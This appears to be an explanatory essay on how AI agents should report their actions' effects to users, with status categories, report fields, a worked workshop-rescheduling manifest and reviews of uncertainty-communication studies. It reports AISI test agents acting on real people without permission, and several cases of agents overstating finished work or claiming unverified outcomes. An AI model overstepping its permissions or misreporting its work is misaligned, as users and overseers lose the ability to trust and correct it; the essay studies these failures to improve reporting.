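Together the logs contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different effects, so an estimated 4 are in neither. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard margin of error would run from zero to about nine.

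The calculation assumes that appearing in one log doesn't make an effect more likely to appear in the other. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. Suppose another 50 effects occurred in suppliers' systems that neither the agent nor the administrator can read. The true total is now 100, but the logs still contain 40 and 30 effects, with 24 in both, so the estimate remains 50. The method can estimate only the number of effects that had some chance of appearing in the logs.

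A partial blind spot distorts the estimate nearly as much as a total one. Suppose that each log records 90% of the 30 effects that are easy to see and 10% of the 70 that are hard to see. On average, each log then contains 34 effects, and 25 of those appear in both. The formula gives a total of about 46 effects, of which the two logs together contain 43. The estimate is therefore that 3 effects are missing, when 57 are.

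Logs that cover different kinds of effects cause the opposite error. If one log mostly covers email and the other payments, they might contain 40 and 30 effects and share only 3. The estimate would be 400, even if the two logs together contained every effect.

The sources an agent has readily available don't suit this method well, because they miss nearly the same things. In the workshop case, the agent's account and its call log would both list the same six actions. The formula would then give 6 × 6 ÷ 6 = 6, with nothing missing, although the courier may have a new delivery date and the caterer may have turned a client away. A more useful second log would come from someone who can see what the agent can't, such as the database's administrator or the caterer.

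## How to state blind spots and uncertainty

After choosing a reporting boundary and a grade of completeness, an author still has to show how much they know about each line of the manifest. "Done" could mean that the agent read the new date back from the database, or only that a server accepted a request. A user would act differently in the two cases, so the manifest should use different words for them.

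### Five statements that are easy to merge

| Statement | When to use it | A sentence that says it well | A sentence that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A later reading, or a reply from the party concerned, shows the effect | "At 10:15 the customer database showed Friday." | "The workshop is on Friday in all your systems." |
| Accepted but not confirmed | A service took the request, but nothing shows the result yet | "Your bank approved a $400 payment at 10:05. The charge hasn't posted." | "The caterer has received your $400." |
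| Expected but not checked | A known rule predicts the effect, but the agent didn't look | "Your eight colleagues' calendars should have moved to Friday. I haven't checked them." | "Your colleagues' calendars now show Friday." |
| Checked and nothing found | The agent looked in a named place at a named time | "At 13:00 I searched your inbox for mail from the caterer's address and found no reply." | "The caterer has no problem with Friday." |
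| Impossible to check from here | The agent has no access to the place where the answer is | "I can't see the caterer's bookings, so I don't know whether it has turned away other work." | "Moving the date didn't affect any other bookings." |

A wrong status can lead another agent that continues the work to fail the task or repeat a step. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents continued tasks after a step that a receipt marked as a success or a failure. The experimenters separately controlled whether the step's effect was present. When the effect was missing, agents completed 45% of tasks after a true report of failure, but only 28% after a false report of success. In tasks where the step had added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared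 with 4% after a true report of success.

"Checked and nothing found" is only as reliable as the search, and the agent may not know how much the search covered. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examined a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its tools returned at most 20 documents under the message "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched for the year 1920. Another returned the message "Searched the FULL text" after reading at most the first million characters.

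Jeffries then gave three models the same tool results in two wordings, one of which stated the results' limits. For three of the four kinds of fault, stating the limits cut the share of answers with unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points. It barely helped with the fourth, in which agents confused two sets of ID numbers. The wording that stated the limits sometimes also included instructions for handling the results, which may explain some of the improvement.

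Asking a second model to check the work didn't solve the problem. For the same three kinds of fault, verifiers accepted a false answer 90 times out of 90 when they saw the original wording, and never when they saw the limits. For the workshop, the agent should therefore record which folder and address it searched, because its search would have missed a reply from the caterer's personal account.

### Seven fields for an entry

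Agents seldom report what they didn't do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares 5,115 agent reports with the logs of the same sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Across all the reports, only 5.3% of claims were about something the agent had not done. A report has to be shorter than the log, but a skipped check may be what the user most needs to hear about. An entry with these fields would prompt the author to include it:

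- Action: the operation, what it changed and when.
- Confirmed effect: what a later reading or reply showed.
- Likely downstream effects: automatic effects and foreseeable reactions that nobody has confirmed, worded as possibilities.
- Evidence: the record behind each claim, such as an order number or the text of a message.
- What is unknown: the open question, and whether the agent tried to answer it.
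- Who could find out: a person or organisation the user can contact.
- Date to look again: when an answer should exist, or the last moment at which it would still help.

Yang and colleagues recommend that when coding agents claim a task is complete, they state which version the claim concerns, the conditions under which they checked it, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, OpenCode, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. They suggest that the agent instead report the test result and add, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

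Evidence should appear next to the claim it supports. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a way to check web agents' work afterwards, gives the example of an agent that reports in its summary that a product meets every requirement, although the agent applied the wrong filters and missed another option. If the summary is separate from the record of the agent's steps, the user has to work out which step supports which claim.

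Authors should also keep their other claims consistent with the unknowns they report. In a case from *DeliverBench* (2026), an AI agent wrote in its audit summary that nobody had verified whether a set of records was complete, but the detailed paper behind the summary still concluded that it was. A manifest headed "Everything is set for Friday" would have the same fault if line (c) reported that the caterer hadn't answered.

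Agents given these fields may not use them well. In Li's simulation, most of the agents that caused duplicates left their list of uncertain operations empty. Ordinary software should fill in the action and the evidence from the call log, and mark the outcome as unknown whenever a call timed out.

### The finished manifest

Suppose that the agent made its last checks at 13:00 on Monday 7 December. The database entry links to an invoice and a delivery of workbooks, and the caterer hasn't replied. The manifest could begin like this:

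> I moved the client workshop from Thursday 10 to Friday 11 December in your calendar and customer database, but the caterer hasn't confirmed Friday. Most urgently, you may need to call the caterer today, and before you change the date again. You can cancel without losing the $400 deposit until Wednesday at 12:00. In order of urgency, you may also need to ask the database's administrator today whether the invoice and the workbook delivery have changed, tell the four outside guests by Wednesday that the old agenda is wrong and ask whether their calendars show Friday, and cancel the booking tool by 20 December if you don't want to pay $20 a month. This manifest lists every call I made from 10:00 to 13:00 on Monday, and what I could read in your calendar, customer database, inbox, card account and website. I can't see the guests' mailboxes, the caterer's systems or the automations connected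 to the database.

The entries follow, with the six-line version on the left for comparison.

| Six-line version | What I did and what the evidence shows | Likely but not confirmed | What I don't know, who could find out, and when to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Moved the calendar event "Client workshop" (12 guests) from Thursday to Friday. Event updated. | At 10:00 I moved the event and asked Google to email all 12 guests. At 13:00 the event still showed Friday. | Your eight colleagues' calendars and all 12 inboxes should have the new date. I can't check them. | Whether the four outside guests' calendars moved. Ask the guests by Wednesday. |
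| (b) Changed the workshop date in the customer database to Friday. Record saved. | At 10:02 I changed the date from Thursday to Friday. At 10:15 the entry showed Friday. | Automations may have changed the linked invoice and workbook delivery. | Which automations ran. The administrator can see this. Ask today. |
| (c) Emailed the caterer about the new date. Message accepted. | At 10:00 your mail provider accepted my email: "The workshop is now on Friday." At 13:00 your inbox had no reply and no bounce. | The caterer may have bought food or turned away other work. | Whether anyone has read the email. Call the caterer today. |
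| (d) Paid a $400 deposit by card. Payment approved. | At 10:05 your bank approved $400 for order 2217. At 13:00 the charge was still pending. | The charge should post by Wednesday. | Whether order 2217 is for Friday. Ask on the same call. Check the final amount on Wednesday. |
| (e) Deleted the public agenda page. Page deleted. | At 10:10 I moved the page to the website's bin. You can restore it until 6 January. At 10:15 its address returned "not found". The Wayback Machine has one copy, from last month. | Some visitors may see the old page until about 10:10 on Tuesday. Search results may show Thursday for longer. | Who downloaded it. Nobody has a full list, but you can ask the guests. Search for the page again on Wednesday. |
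| (f) Scheduled a reminder email; started a $20-a-month trial of a booking tool. Reminder scheduled; trial active. | Your scheduled mail has a reminder to 12 guests for Wednesday at 10:00. It names Room 4. The trial is active, and the tool can read your calendar. | The tool will charge $20 a month from 21 December ($240 over 12 months). | Whether the room will change first. Compare the reminder with your calendar on Wednesday at 09:00. If you cancel the trial, remove the calendar access too. |

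Both versions are true, but a user who saw only the six lines would have no reason to call the caterer before Wednesday noon. The full version is much longer, so it starts with the tasks, ordered by deadline and by how serious a mistake would be. A user who stops reading after the fourth task has still seen the most urgent ones. The agent could also consider how likely each mistake is, but for most of these tasks it would be guessing.

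### How AISI worded an incident report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to describe effects it could only partly see. During security tests in July 2026, some of its agents acted on real people and software projects without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". The technical version, which Willison (2026) quotes, reads "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted".

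Both sentences allow for harm that AISI didn't find. AISI also gives the dates of the activity (25 to 28 July) and explains that it reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert analysis, which helps readers judge how hard it looked. It reports that some actions had a limited effect in the real world, so it doesn't equate "no harm found" with "no effects".

AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts, and that it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. "Yet" suggests that the investigation is continuing, and AISI says it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by the evaluator METR. It gives no dates for either, so readers don't know when to check for updates.

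AISI could stop its own agents, but it worked with GitHub to remove what they had left behind and to notify the users they had interacted with. An ordinary manifest also depends on outside help, so each entry names someone who could find out what the agent could not observe.

AISI's statement of "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios" is weaker because it leaves out who looked for such activity and where.

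Careful wording can also get lost when other people repeat it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* kept the limit on the claim by reporting that the institute "found no evidence that anyone was harmed". Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* says "No real-world harm was thought to have resulted", which omits who thought so. A user may forward a single line of a manifest to a colleague, so the limit should be in the same sentence as the claim or the next one.

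### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

A company might leave doubts out of its agent's manifests for fear that users will stop trusting the agent. The best evidence on whether stating doubts reduces trust comes from news and statistics. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments and a field test with 5,780 people in total. They studied uncertainty about present and past facts, which also make up most of a manifest.

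In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
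|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number and slightly raised trust in the writers, but both differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Across all four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03. Stating the uncertainty in a sentence reduced them by 0.55 and 0.21. In the field test, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

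Adding only the word "estimated" to a number didn't make people see it as more uncertain. Readers may overlook "should" in a manifest just as easily, so adding "I haven't checked" is safer.

Most unknowns in a manifest have no range because they are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the caterer has agreed to Friday. The author can still give times, counts and names. It is unclear whether these details would protect trust as the ranges did, because the sentence that reduced trust was both verbal and vague, and either could have been the cause. Some loss of trust would be appropriate, because a user should rely less on a line that nobody has confirmed.

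### What readers do when an AI system expresses doubt

Findings on AI systems are more mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on a model appropriately and others didn't.

Confidence labels are a poor choice for a manifest because people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. A user who sees "high confidence" in a manifest could therefore skip a check that the agent hasn't done either. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how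 people judged a chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct.

Giving people more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't always make them check its answers more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word.

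People who saw scores for each word agreed with the AI more often than those who saw none (73% against 67%). People who saw scores for each step were less likely to click on a source (32% against 56%) or search the web (25% against 34%). Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that people with step-by-step scores felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. A user could likewise treat reading a detailed list of unknowns as a substitute for checking.

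Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A developer who tunes an agent's wording for good ratings may make it express the wrong amount of doubt. Xu, Song and Lee report that a medium level of expressed uncertainty did better than a high or low level on all their measures, regardless of how accurate the answers were. An agent that always sounded moderately unsure might do well in such a test, but its users couldn't tell which effects it had confirmed, such as a database entry, and which it hadn't, such as the result of an unanswered email.

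### Do long caveats go unread?

Most people have learned to skip warnings, so they may also skip a manifest full of caveats. An agent could also use the manifest to excuse careless work. If it writes "I haven't checked" six times, it is being honest, but it has left all the checking to the user.

There is weak evidence for the first worry. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts on finance, medicine and AI, with general disclaimers in different positions. The position had no significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them, and some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty that made the text more believable. But the study was small, and people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one in bold (3.40), so the question may not have measured that influence well.

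A ranked list of specific unknowns seems to work better than general labels. Mei, Liu and colleagues (*U-Lens*, 2026) asked 18 people to verify AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate, and allowed them only five checks per text. Each person did this once with every sentence labelled as having low, medium or high support, and once with a ranked list of specific doubts that explained what might be wrong and how to check it.

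With the ranked list, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, and their notes to the teammate scored 3.59 out of 5 instead of 2.75, but their judgements weren't reliably more accurate. The list also had weaknesses that a manifest can share. Eight people found the explanations too long or repetitive, and six worried about fragmented reading or missing problems that weren't on the list.

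These results favour a short ranked list with the details below it, but they don't resolve the worry about careless work. To address that worry, "I can't check" and "I haven't checked" need different standards. Software can compare each "I can't check" with the agent's permissions and reject it if the agent had access. The agent should give a reason for each "I haven't checked", and if the check would take one call, it should make the call instead.

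Developers also need to avoid rewarding vagueness. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent scored only on avoiding false claims would do best by leaving things out. They propose testing whether a scoring method can distinguish overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports of the same work. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have updated seven places in a program when one was unfinished. They recommend that the corrected report keep the six finished updates and flag the unfinished one, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress.

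Nobody appears to have tested any of this on agent manifests. Yang and colleagues describe their own advice on reports as design proposals whose effect on readers' decisions is untested. The closest work is probably *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of how people check a computer-using agent. People missed small but important errors when they saw a long list of steps with summaries in between. However, the tasks involved answering questions rather than sending messages or making payments that affect third parties.

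A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group the six-line version, a second group the same six lines with a general warning, and a third the full manifest. The workbook delivery would still be set for Thursday, and they would count how many people discovered this, how many called the caterer before the deadline, and how many calls were unnecessary. They should also include a fault that the full manifest doesn't mention, to see whether people who read the manifest are more likely than the others to miss it.
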